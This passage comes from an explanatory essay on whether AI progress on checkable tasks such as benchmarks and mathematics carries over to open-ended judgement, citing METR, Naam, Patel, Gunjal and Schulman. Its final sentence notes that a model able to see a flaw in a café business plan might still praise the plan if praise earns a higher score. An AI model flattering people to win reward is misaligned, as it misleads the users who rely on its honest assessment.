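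METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similar gap. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks that leading models could complete had been doubling every four months. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with internal data from two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based estimate of task length was 33 times the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times the figure from Google's. Real work differs from benchmarks in other ways too, so checkability probably explains only part of the difference.

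Patel draws the opposite conclusion from the progress in mathematics. He accepts that models have been better at solving well-defined problems than at asking deep questions, but argues that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand new concepts, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training more efficient, which it can measure. Models that are good at well-defined problems could therefore automate much of AI research. Patel expects this to produce many years' worth of progress in one year, and AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

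On this view, progress would spread because automated researchers would invent better ways to train advisers, even if solving equations did not directly make a model a better adviser. The disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues is therefore partly about whether AI research is a checkable task. Measuring a training method's efficiency is checkable, but deciding which methods are worth trying may depend on the judgement missing from the rejected papers.

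The evidence is mixed on whether skill carries over directly between open-ended and checkable tasks. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with science rubrics improved performance on multiple-choice questions, a transfer from open-ended tasks to checkable ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions did better than using either alone. If skill at closed problems had carried over completely, the rubrics should have added little. Reinforcement learning may also have side effects. 张 reports that John Schulman said in Patel's September discussion that models trained this way tend to reuse the same themes and character names in their stories.

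Schulman was otherwise optimistic, and expected AI to surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work on a computer within three or four years. But he thought people would still have to define what they want, even if AI did all the technical work. He said companies need large teams for this stage of training because people must judge how a model should behave in countless situations. A model capable of noticing that the café plan leaves out the rent could still praise the plan if praise earns a higher score.
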